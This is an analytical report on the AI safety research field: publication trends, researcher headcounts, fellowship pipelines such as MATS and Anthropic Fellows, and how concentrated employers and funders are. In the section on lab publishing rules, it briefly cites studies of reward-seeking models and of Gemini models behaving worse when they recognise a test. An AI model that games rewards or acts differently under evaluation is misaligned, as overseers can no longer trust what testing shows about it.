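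The companies wrote fewer papers, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. Citations measure influence imperfectly, since researchers will cite a lab's paper about a famous model whatever its quality. Even so, the labs probably influence what others study more than their share of papers suggests.

The difference is much larger among philanthropic funders. The three-conference project found 120 papers that credited Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund, the next highest, and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy's 120 papers are about a fifth of those with any known tie to a safety organisation or funder, but only about 5% of all the safety papers. These counts leave out indirect support, because a fellow whose programme depends on a grant may thank the programme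 but not its funder.

### Most of the growth comes from the wider field

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. Another 45 papers from 2026 are not counted because their titles had changed and they could not be matched to a full text. The annual total rose by 945 papers between those two years, and 145 of those had such a tie, so about 85% of the increase came from papers without one.

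Nine papers are too few to establish a starting share, so the project's totals give a better comparison. The project found ties to the listed organisations for about 600 papers over all years. Subtracting the 150 from 2026 leaves about 450 of roughly 1,350 earlier papers, or a third. The 2026 share is about half that, a larger drop than the project's phrase "slightly shrinking" implies. The listed organisations published more papers every year, but the wider field grew faster.

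Missed matches are unlikely to explain the fall. The researchers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share from 16% to about 17%. Even if all 45 papers without a full text were connected, the share would reach only 20%. It would have stayed at a third only if the search had missed more than half of the connected papers in 2026. Gaps in the list of organisations are a more serious possibility, especially if the list lacks recently founded groups, because their absence would affect the latest years most.

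A second objection is that conference papers are only part of what the core organisations produce. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took preprints from lab websites because new safety research often appears there or in blog posts before peer review. Strauss and colleagues had to do something similar for Anthropic, because OpenAlex, the research database they used, contained none of its papers.

Evaluation groups have about 17% of the staff counted in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, but evaluations of dangerous capabilities make up only 2% of the conference papers. The categories don't match exactly, but a gap this large also suggests that these groups publish much of their work as reports. If the core organisations have moved more of their output away from conferences, their share of all safety research has fallen less than their share of the conference papers.

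*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a 2026 forum post, describes a database that includes work published outside conferences. Its compiler began with about 350 papers, collected about 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and kept those that Anthropic's Claude models confidently classified as AI safety. The database now has close to 4,000 papers, compared with about 2,300 at the three conferences since 2020. It underrepresents blog posts, and readers pointed out that it had nothing from Distill, an online journal that published early interpretability research.

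The compiler, a newcomer with a month in the field, had the impression that most of the papers were not substantive and that their authors were mainly trying to build academic careers. This was not measured, but if papers from the wider field are more often only loosely about safety, research on alignment itself may have shifted towards outsiders less than the conference counts suggest. The three-conference project can't settle this because its researchers left out a score for relevance to existential risk, having found that language models judge it poorly.

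A paper without a tie to a listed organisation may also come from someone the core organisations trained. A former MATS fellow who now publishes from a university department would count as part of the wider field unless the paper credited a listed organisation. The finding is therefore strong evidence that safety publishing has spread to more institutions, but weaker evidence that the new authors are independent of the core.

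ETO's *AI safety*, a data page for 2019 to 2024, covers the wider field, using a very broad definition of safety. It ranks Carnegie Mellon University first with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. The highest-ranked company is seventh. Output grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India over the period. These figures make the shortage of Chinese groups in McAleese's headcount look more important, although many of the articles would not qualify as alignment research.

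The American share of safety articles was 40% in ETO's first release and 21% in the latest, but the fall is hard to interpret because ETO improved its records of authors' affiliations between releases, and some articles still lack this information.

### Thousands of authors and hundreds of full-time researchers

In their co-authorship study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) counted 9,634 people whose papers at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 matched only safety keywords. That is 16 times McAleese's 604 FTEs. Only 1,233 of them had two or more papers in the collection, about twice McAleese's figure.

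Much of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things. The author total covers six years and counts a student who helped with one experiment the same as someone who works on safety full time. An FTE count adds up working time at one moment. If each of the 8,401 people with a single paper spent three months on it, their work would total about 2,100 person-years, or an average of 350 FTEs over the six years. The three months are only an assumption, but the calculation shows how thousands of authors can amount to a few hundred full-time researchers.

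The definition of safety matters at least as much. Roytburg and Miller included robustness and explainability in general. They searched by keyword, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers. Silva matched many of their papers by title and found that only 27% of the matched papers they had labelled safety belonged to the narrower safety class. Most of the others were about reliability or general machine learning. If the same proportion applied to authors, about 2,600 people would have written at least one safety paper in the narrower sense, and about 340 would have written two or more.

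Those adjusted figures are rough, because authors may not divide in the same way as papers, and several omissions make them too low. The collection lacks the 2025 papers from ICML and NeurIPS, which came out while safety publishing was growing fastest. It also excludes staff who write reports instead of conference papers. A single ethics keyword, such as "transparency" or "copyright", was enough to move an author into a mixed category. This was more likely for people who wrote more papers, and about half of all authors with at least two papers ended up there, probably including some full-time safety researchers.

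The author data are therefore consistent with the earlier estimate of around 1,000 people working on technical alignment, but too imprecise to improve it. They are better evidence of how many people contribute occasionally. Even on the narrower definition, several times as many people have probably written only one safety paper as have written two or more.

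## How fellowships select, train and place new researchers

Fellowships are the usual way into the field. An April 2026 estimate was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish one that year, several times the number of new jobs that published headcounts imply. Programme staff and mentors therefore have a large say in who joins the field and what newcomers learn to work on.

### From a first course to a fellowship

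Many people begin with an online course, such as BlueDot Impact's, or with a student group at their university. Some then join SPAR, a remote programme in which volunteers work part-time on a mentor's project, or ARENA, a bootcamp that teaches the engineering skills needed for experiments on language models. Paid full-time fellowships usually come next, and safety organisations hire from them.

Few people take every step, and most fellows seem to arrive without an earlier fellowship. Of 647 past and current fellows at nine of the more advanced programmes, 80 had done another fellowship before and 72 did another afterwards. Although 218 of them had been in MATS, only 13 had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, and 7 between MATS and ARENA. These counts rely on individual profiles and include people still in their programme, so they miss some repeat fellowships. Some people do several fellowships,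 and *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, from the ERA programme in Cambridge, England, includes a researcher with a doctorate in alignment who had already completed two.

MATS is the largest full-time programme, with about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. It offered those fellows $15,000 for 12 weeks, a $12,000 computing budget, and free housing, meals and travel. About 75% of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months with full funding. MATS added an autumn cohort in 2026, bringing it to three a year, and will pay winter 2027 fellows $6,400 a month.

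Anthropic Fellows spend four months on questions that match the company's research priorities, and Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Astra, at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, has mentors from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. At LASR, in London, fellows form teams and learn what their project is only after they are admitted. Smaller programmes include Pivotal, also in London, and the spring fellowship of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI).

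| Programme | Length and place | Pay | Size | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, Berkeley or London | $6,400 a month (winter 2027) | about 120 (summer 2026) | about 100, from labs, nonprofits and governments |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | stipend, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | over 200 since early 2025 | Anthropic researchers |
| Astra | 6 months on one track, Berkeley | paid | – | staff of labs, nonprofits and government institutes |
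| SPAR | part-time, remote | none | about 300 in one 2025 round | applicants apply to particular mentors' projects |
| LASR | full-time, London | paid | – | mentors supervise teams |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks, London | paid | 38 in 2025 | individual mentors |
| CBAI | about 10 weeks, Cambridge, Massachusetts | paid | up to 15 | mentors and in-house research managers |

Admission rates differ widely. SPAR accepted about 18% of applicants in autumn 2025, while Pivotal usually accepts about 3%. Some programmes share their assessments. Astra accepts the coding-test score and references that an applicant has already given MATS, and MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* examines a take-home test that MATS shares with the Anthropic Fellows programme. Sharing saves applicants time, but one misleading result can count against them at more than one programme.

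### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

A detailed account of MATS's selection process appeared online in May 2026, unsigned and outside MATS's official website. The data almost certainly come from MATS. The overview, MATS (2026), uses applications and mentor ratings from five cohorts, which an outsider would be unlikely to have. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* attributes one step of the work to someone called Sanyu, and MATS's staff profile *Sanyu Rajakumar* describes the programme manager who runs the application process. The cohort size also matches the official figures.

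The commentary is less reliable than the data tables beside it. It contradicts them in several places, and a reference to a file of instructions for Anthropic's Claude suggests that a language model did part of the analysis.

According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied and 126 received an offer.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
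| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Received a work test, interview or other follow-up | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The start and end of this table are more certain than the middle. The 126 applicants with offers and the 63 on the waiting list add up to the 189 who were ranked. But the number of empirical-track applicants who reached the mentors is 638 in one part of the analysis and 791 in another.

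Applicants to MATS first described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks, such as empirical work, theory or policy. A language model removed about a tenth of them for clearly falling short. Language models then scored the remaining applications against written criteria, and this step eliminated 1,187 people, more than any other. MATS forbids applicants from using a language model to write any part of the application, except on tests where this is allowed.

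The empirical track attracted 1,683 of the applicants. Its score was:

Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). Relevance is 1 if the applicant's experience is close to the work of their chosen mentors, 0.85 if adjacent and 0.60 if distant.

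Under the relevance discount, a newcomer with equal marks in every category loses a fifth of their total score if their experience counts as distant. Their mark for research skills would have to be two thirds higher than that of someone with directly relevant experience to earn the same credit.

Some people reached the mentors by other routes. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 14 people who advanced because of an excellent coding test and 133 whom a language model had recommended to particular mentors. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, ran a separate selection. Of the 23 trainees from his process who also appeared in the main one, 14 had failed the scoring step. Mentors included 8 of those 14 in their ranked lists, and 5 of the 9 who had passed. The score therefore did not distinguish the trainees whom mentors ranked from the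 others, although the group is small and Nanda had already selected everyone in it.

In the last stage, applicants applied to individual mentors or teams, who set work tests, held interviews and ranked the applicants they wanted. Mentors also saw a language model's advice on whether each applicant suited their work. The model recommended 91% of the pairings it assessed, so even random recommendations at that rate would have included most of the pairings that mentors ranked. MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* nevertheless presents the advice as a good screen, because 251 of the 257 rankings went to applicants the model had recommended to that mentor.

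The model's advice had some predictive value. Mentors ranked 5.9% of the applicants it strongly recommended to them, 2.1% of those it weakly recommended and 0.7% of those it recommended rejecting. Because mentors saw the advice before they decided, it may have caused some of that agreement.

### How well the scores predict research performance

MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that, in the empirical track, a random successful applicant scored higher than a random unsuccessful one 82% of the time among all applicants and 68% of the time among those who reached the mentors. Guessing would give 50%. The 82% figure is partly circular, because a low score kept most people from reaching the mentors who could have ranked them.

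Both figures cover who gets in, not how well they do afterwards. Mentors have not yet rated the summer 2026 fellows in this dataset, so the evidence on performance comes from earlier cohorts. In three of them, the information in applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings. A standard coding test predicted admission well in those cohorts but barely correlated with the ratings.

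That result is weaker evidence against the test than it looks. If MATS admits mainly people with high scores, the differences between their scores are small and will predict little, even if the test would distinguish strong from weak applicants in the whole pool. The mentors' ratings are also imprecise. Mentors rated several qualities separately, but people rated highly on one were usually rated highly on the others, as if each mentor had formed one overall impression.

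MATS shares a take-home test with Anthropic. Among 87 people who took it, the correlation between MATS's application score and the test result was 0.05, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.26. Nearly all of them had already passed a demanding selection process, so this correlation may not hold across all applicants.

Many rejected applicants would therefore probably have done about as well as some of the fellows. Some of them get in later. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 567 people who had applied before, about a quarter of applicants. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. The returning applicants may have improved, or weaker candidates may have given up after their first rejection, but the data don't show which.

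### How mentors pass on research agendas

A MATS fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week and usually also meets a research manager weekly for help with planning and obstacles. Mentors influence the choice of project to varying degrees, according to the MATS programme page for summer 2026. A team working on cybersecurity benchmarks set the project's direction and let fellows decide how to carry it out. A mentor in AI control offered several projects and also accepted proposals. Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, planned to settle on a topic with each fellow by the second week.

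The largest group, the "megastream", begins with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitch projects. Fellows spend about a week trying some out, then state their preferences. The person who pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and makes the main decisions about it. Fellows can pitch projects too, but most of the options come from people already working at a few organisations.

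Fellows also pick up their mentors' assumptions about the problem. In a 2024 survey by MATS, one former fellow wrote that "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers" had been the most valuable part. Another described learning about the field by "osmosis" from seminars, other fellows and conversations at parties. Of the respondents, 72% called mentoring either the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. Newcomers who learn this way don't have to work out the field from scattered papers, but they can also pick up a mentor's mistakes because they have little independent knowledge to check them against.

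A popular mentor can influence many people in this way. Nanda has supervised about 60 MATS fellows, equal to a tenth of the 604 technical FTEs in McAleese's 2025 count, although some of those fellows have presumably left the field.

The choice of mentors also influences the mix of research agendas. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked MATS for a total of 223 fellows, when it expected to admit 80. MATS therefore consults experts on the quality of different research directions and tries to include a range of views. The mix can still be lopsided. According to MATS, 52% of fellows' final presentations in the winter 2023–24 cohort featured interpretability.

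Mentoring narrows the field only if the mentors think alike or a few of them train a large share of the newcomers. The summer 2026 mentors included the Alignment Research Center's theorists and people who run experiments on current models, so fellows in the same cohort learned different approaches. The Anthropic programme has less variety because one company's staff propose the projects.

### Where alumni go

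Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, wrote in a fundraising post that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety and 10% have founded safety organisations or teams. He did not explain there how the figures were calculated.

The figure was similar in the 2024 survey, at 78% of 72 respondents. Of all respondents, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, and 29% did alignment research independently. "Working on safety" thus included many people without an employer, some of whom lived on short-term grants.

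About 85 of the alumni did not reply, a response rate of 46%. The true share working on alignment could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 did, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably well inside that range, but somewhat below the reported 78% if people who left the field were less likely to answer.

A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies, of which the analysis uses 106. MATS warns that people who are successful and still involved were more likely to respond. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The accompanying commentary wrongly has skills trailing behind connections and résumés. There is something to its broader point, though, because the résumé, connections and references together received 75 mentions, more than twice as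 many as skill. (Some people named more than one benefit.)

The survey's figures on employers are unusable. They show 94% of respondents from the most recent cohort working at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs. Almost every respondent would have to be counted in both categories, so the categories or the coding are probably wrong.

Anthropic's programme leads more directly to a job, because the company that trains the fellows can also hire them. *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, an unofficial copy of an earlier programme page, states that over 40% of the first cohort joined the company full-time. Anthropic now puts the share at over 35% across all past cohorts. These figures are harder to inflate than survey results, since the company knows whom it hired, but they don't show how many of those people it would have hired without the programme.

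### More fellows than jobs

McAleese's curve shows the technical field growing by 21% a year. From a base of 604 FTEs, that is about 127 new posts in a year, or one for every 16 to 20 people who finish a fellowship in 2026. If 80% of those fellows found full-time safety jobs, they would fill 1,600 to 2,000 new posts and the field would grow to about four times its size in one year. At least one of these figures must be wrong or measure something different.

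The figure of 127 is too low, because MATS alone has roughly 300 fellows a year, and they would take about 150 posts if 49% of them found jobs, as in the 2024 survey. Anthropic's hiring also suggests that the headcount was incomplete. If most of its 200 fellows have finished, the 35% it hired come to 50 to 70 people, more than the 40 FTEs that McAleese listed for all of Anthropic's safety research in 2025.

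A more generous calculation starts with 1,000 technical researchers and annual growth of 30%, which gives 300 new posts a year. If a tenth of existing staff leave each year (an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured it), employers need another 100 people to replace them. Policy and governance might add 150 posts, if the workforce of 500 FTEs there grows equally fast. The total is about 550 posts a year, and fellows compete for them with experienced people from other fields.

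The number of fellows also needs correcting, because some people finish two programmes and are counted twice. Removing as much as a fifth of the total for repeats would leave 1,600 to 2,000 people. If the estimate includes SPAR, two rounds of 300 volunteers would make up about a quarter of the original total, and many of them are probably students not yet looking for a job.

Even with all these corrections, there are posts for at most about a third of finishing fellows. The rest must return to their studies, live on grants, start another fellowship or work on something else. The 80% figure may be roughly right for early MATS cohorts if it includes independent researchers, but it can't be right for fellowships in general.

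Fellows also do a good deal of research before they have a job. If 2,000 to 2,500 people each worked full-time for three months, they would contribute 500 to 625 FTEs over the year, about as much as everyone in McAleese's technical count. Part-time programmes make the real figure lower, but a substantial part of the field's research at any moment probably still comes from people on temporary placements, under supervisors who have other jobs.

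### Why senior mentors are scarce

Late in 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mainly in technical safety. Many organisations had money to hire but too few senior people to supervise new staff. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before supervision suffers, so employers look for people who need little help. Some large organisations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. MATS chose whom to interview and benefits from demand for training, so the interviews are better evidence of how employers explain their choices than of how many posts go unfilled.

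Eighty-seven people volunteered to mentor for MATS, but this is no sign that organisations can absorb the fellows they train, because employing a junior researcher demands much more than mentoring one. A MATS mentor can spend an hour or two a week on a fellow for three months, while MATS pays the stipend and provides a research manager. An employer takes on a junior researcher for years and has to find useful work for them throughout. Training more fellows may even worsen the shortage of supervision if it takes senior researchers' time away from their own staff.

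Scarce supervision makes a mentor's opinion especially valuable in hiring. Employers told MATS that they trusted having worked with someone, or a recommendation from a known safety researcher, more than interviews, credentials or publications. Academic references helped little because, as one employer put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some employers wanted fellows to leave with a standard evaluation of their judgement, speed and independence. That would make references easier to compare, but it would also make it even riskier for fellows to disagree with a mentor's approach.

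Employers also expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years. Juniors often miss design flaws in AI-generated code that experienced engineers can see. If organisations hire fewer juniors for this reason, fewer people will gain the experience they need to become mentors.

### Do the programmes narrow the field?

Critics of MATS say it increasingly selects people who can run machine-learning experiments quickly but have thought little about why AI might be dangerous. Its defenders reply that most mentors want those experimental skills and that researchers can learn strategy on the job. They also say the fellows have become technically stronger.

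MATS mentors' average ratings for four successive cohorts before summer 2026 were all between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, which supports neither a decline nor an improvement. But the mentors changed over that time, and a mentor who wants fast experiments will give high marks for them, so stable ratings can't show whether MATS rewards the right skills.

Short programmes also favour projects that lead quickly to a paper. At the end of the winter 2023–24 cohort, over 60% of fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to their career. A fellow in that position has good reason to choose a project that will produce a paper in three months, even if their mentor would prefer them to think about a harder question.

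The admissions data contain more direct signs of narrowing. Applicants in summer 2026 had to put several AI risks in order, and MATS scored how closely their answers matched a reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth for agreement and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Mentors also ranked 19.6% of the applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the others.

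The people MATS admits are more likely than other applicants to agree with the field's priorities and to have a contact in it, but neither comparison proves that MATS prefers people who share its views or already know its members. Someone who has read widely about AI safety may agree with the reference order and also write a better application. A referee in the field may have taught the applicant useful skills.

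The best argument for the programmes is that they admit people whom a university might not. Anthropic does not require a doctorate, publications or earlier work in machine learning, and has had successful fellows from physics and cybersecurity. Pivotal's *9 Weeks of Mentored AI Safety Research in London* mentions fellows ranging from an 18-year-old undergraduate to a software engineer with 20 years of experience. MATS explicitly looks for people whom traditional routes overlook, and about half of its fellows come from outside the United States.

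In the 2024 alumni survey, 40% of respondents had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. This shows that the programme was open to people without advanced degrees, though many of them could presumably have entered a doctoral programme instead.

The applicants have also become more academic. In MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share with a doctorate rises from 20% to 28% over four cohorts, while the share with only a bachelor's degree falls from 44% to 35%. (The commentary describes the reverse. The figures for summer 2026 add up to only 75%, so they can't extend the trend.)

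MATS's scoring system may work against the programme's aim of finding unusual people. Before summer 2026, each mentor or team reviewed its own applicants, so an outsider needed to persuade only one of them. Research areas look for different strengths: interpretability mentors favoured mathematics and research skills, while those in control and oversight gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. MATS now removes most applicants before any mentor chooses, using a single score that discounts distant experience. On the empirical track, 892 applicants failed that step and had no special route around it. None received a ranking, but mentors considered hardly any of them, so this is weak evidence of how many would have made good researchers.

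## How concentrated employers and funders are

Dozens of organisations employ technical safety researchers, but most of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The frontier labs' share of the jobs could be anywhere from under 10% to about 40%, depending on who counts as a safety researcher.

### Employers

The staff numbers in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* are informed guesses, so the percentages here are rough. The largest employer on the list is the British government's AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs, followed by Anthropic (40), METR (31), Google DeepMind (30) and Apart Research (30). These five have 181 of the 604 FTEs, or 30%. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together have 85, or 14%.

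The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, takes every employer into account. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one employer's share of all FTEs. H is 1 if there is a single employer and 1/n if there are n employers of equal size. Because the shares are squared, the AI Security Institute adds a hundred times as much to the index as a group of five people does. H for the whole list is 0.032, the same as for 31 employers of equal size. Under American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 0.18, so the field is far below that threshold.

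The result depends heavily on how many academics the list omits and on the lab figures, which are among its least reliable.

| Assumption | Total FTEs | Share of the three labs | Share of the five largest employers | H | Equal employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 604 | 14% | 30% | 0.032 | 31 |
| Each of the three labs is three times as large | 774 | 33% | 43% | 0.056 | 18 |
| OpenAI has 200, the rest as listed | 789 | 34% | 44% | 0.083 | 12 |
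| 400 more academics, in groups of five | 1,004 | 8% | 18% | 0.014 | 73 |

Replacing McAleese's figure of 85 safety staff at three labs with Olson's figure of 373 at four would raise the labs' share to 42%. None of these assumptions brings H close to 0.18.

The figure of 200 for OpenAI comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs its board's safety committee and described its staffing in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) lists the teams he described. One works on guardrails and evaluations, one on the company's framework for dangerous capabilities, one on alignment, and one on the document that sets out how models should behave. Others carry out investigations. Only some of these people do what McAleese would call technical safety research, but his figure of 15 still looks too low.

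Google DeepMind's safety staff are also hard to count. In 2024 its safety researchers thought any figure from 30 to 50 was defensible for the teams working on alignment and severe risks, excluding people who work on the safety of current products. The boundary has since become less clear. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the alignment team used to do much of the work on the company's framework for severe risks, but that this work now involves "a huge number of teams across Google". Anthropic has probably hired more of its own former fellows than the 40 people on McAleese's list. Tripling the figures for all three labs is therefore a plausible guess, but nobody has counted their staff using a common definition.

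OpenAI also reorganises its safety teams often, so counts by team soon go out of date. It had dissolved its superalignment and AGI readiness teams before Kolter spoke, and he said other teams were doing some of their research. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the mission alignment team's seven employees elsewhere in early 2026. Despite its name, that team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission, so its closure is weak evidence of a cut in alignment research.

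In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems left. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that safety had come under a research lead for the second time in less than two years.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides agree that senior staff now lead the work on biological and cyber risks separately, but disagree about whether what remains still counts as a team.

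These moves probably changed the number of safety researchers very little. But if OpenAI has 200 safety staff, the July reorganisation changed the chain of command for up to a quarter of the adjusted list. A similar decision at a typical nonprofit would affect about ten people.

Of the fourteen organisations on McAleese's list with at least 15 FTEs, twelve have their main office in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. These twelve account for half of the 604 FTEs, although some of their staff work elsewhere. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advertises a job in San Francisco. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) says that Google DeepMind's alignment team is flexible about location, but that most people will be most productive in San Francisco or London. The two areas' share of the wider field is probably lower, because the list omits many Chinese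 groups and university researchers.

### Why the labs may matter more than their headcount

Some experiments are only practical inside a frontier lab. In a recruitment post, Farquhar and Shah write that their team can do such work because it has the strongest models, information about how the company made them and a lot of computing power. Although the post is meant to attract applicants, its basic point is hard to dispute. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer, so a university can't make its own.

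Transformer reports that access varies within AI companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do. Google DeepMind also releases tools for outsiders, including one for studying the internals of its Gemma 3 model, which anyone can download.

Labs also pay more. Transformer puts the average stipend of a computer-science doctoral student at about a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff. This compares students with experienced employees, so it overstates the pay gap between people doing the same job, but it fairly describes the choice facing a student who could leave for a lab.

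Some of the labs' influence reaches people they don't employ. Shah and Farquhar say their team advised on over 70 pieces of outside research in two years. Many of the ideas it shares need no special access, so outsiders can pursue them just as well. This may help explain why other organisations led most of the conference safety papers that had a Google DeepMind author. Former members of the team now work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI Security Institute, among other places, and presumably took some of its approach with them.

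Labs also control what their staff publish. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their rules from around 2022, as they began to commercialise their products. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity for fear of professional retaliation, described the company's review as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who looked for unflattering implications in papers and blog posts. Most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than the quality of the work.

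He said this also affected which projects people chose, since few want to spend months on work they may not be allowed to publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about AI's future benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. The article includes no reply from OpenAI.

That is very little testimony, and all of it concerns one company. OpenAI staff do publish unwelcome results, such as the reward-seeking study they wrote with Apollo Research. Google DeepMind's team published evidence that its Gemini models may behave worse when they recognise a test. Review doesn't stop every unfavourable paper, but published papers can't show how many projects researchers dropped or never started.

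Researchers may also worry about losing their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI defended its dismissal of several safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust". The researchers claim that the dismissals will make safety staff afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). If they are right, the effect will be strongest among people who would struggle to get comparable access elsewhere.

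### Funders

Philanthropic money is far more concentrated than employment. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest, estimates what 11 funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and what they will give in 2026. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | 72% | $1,000m | 56% |
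| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 11% | $350m | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250m | 14% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | 6% | $30m | 2% |
| Macroscopic | $30m | 5% | $100m | 6% |
| Six others | $29m | 5% | $50m | 3% |

The 2025 amounts give a Herfindahl index of 0.54, equivalent to fewer than two equal-sized funders. The 2026 amounts give 0.38, equivalent to between two and three.

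The fall is less certain than it looks from those numbers. The estimate for Longview, which mainly advises rich donors on where to give, doubles its total for the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million includes funding for biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Without the foundation, Coefficient's expected share in 2026 would be 65%. The bulletin also counts some money twice, when one funder gives through another, and leaves out any grants Coefficient did not make public.

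80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives similar figures for Coefficient, over $400 million in 2025 and over $1 billion planned for 2026. All donors together gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. The article discloses that Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the author's former employer, and the 2025 figure came from Coefficient. Transformer's total is much lower, at more than $205 million since January 2024, presumably because it covers fewer of the grants. All of these sums include policy and other non-technical work, and none of the sources gives a figure for technical alignment alone.

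Small grants come from more funders than large grants do. Manifund, an online platform whose regrantors make their own decisions, made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000. Coefficient made 226, averaging about $1.8 million. An independent researcher who needs a few months' pay can therefore apply to several funders, while an organisation that needs millions has few alternatives to Coefficient.

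There are fewer major donors than funders. Most of Coefficient's money comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Another wealthy donor, Jaan Tallinn, funds SFF. He and Moskovitz both support Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses SFF's method for choosing grants. 80,000 Hours notes that Good Ventures has stopped funding some of Coefficient's causes, so one donor's change of mind can end support for a whole area of work.

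### The people who decide on grants

A 2026 estimate put the number of AI safety grantmakers at 30 to 60 worldwide. The bulletin counts 109 staff at its 11 funders, 70 of them at Coefficient, but that total probably includes people who don't decide on grants. If 50 people direct the $1.78 billion expected for 2026, each is responsible for about $36 million on average.

That is close to what Coefficient tells applicants. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that a new grantmaker there would probably direct over $30 million in the first year, and perhaps over $100 million. Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, was recruiting for these jobs, so he had reason to stress their influence.

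Besides choosing among applications, Coefficient's grantmakers increasingly identify gaps in the field, decide what kind of organisation could fill them and recruit people to found those organisations. Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals to free staff for this work. Its staff therefore influence which organisations exist as well as which ones grow.

One reader asked Muehlhauser why groups such as METR, Apollo Research and MATS could still use more money if Coefficient had more than it could spend. He declined to discuss particular groups, but gave several general reasons. Some organisations want money from other funders, which is scarcer, so that they depend less on Coefficient. Some could use more money productively, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Others are waiting because Coefficient's staff are too busy to review them, so even a group it approves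 of may be unable to expand for months.

Another reader doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. The reader divided an estimated 1,400 people in AI safety by 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 people each, and many of those people work at companies or in governments that don't need grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that finding or creating good projects takes far more time than approving them, but the reader was not persuaded. Whether or not there is a shortage, a few dozen people make most of the decisions about philanthropic money.

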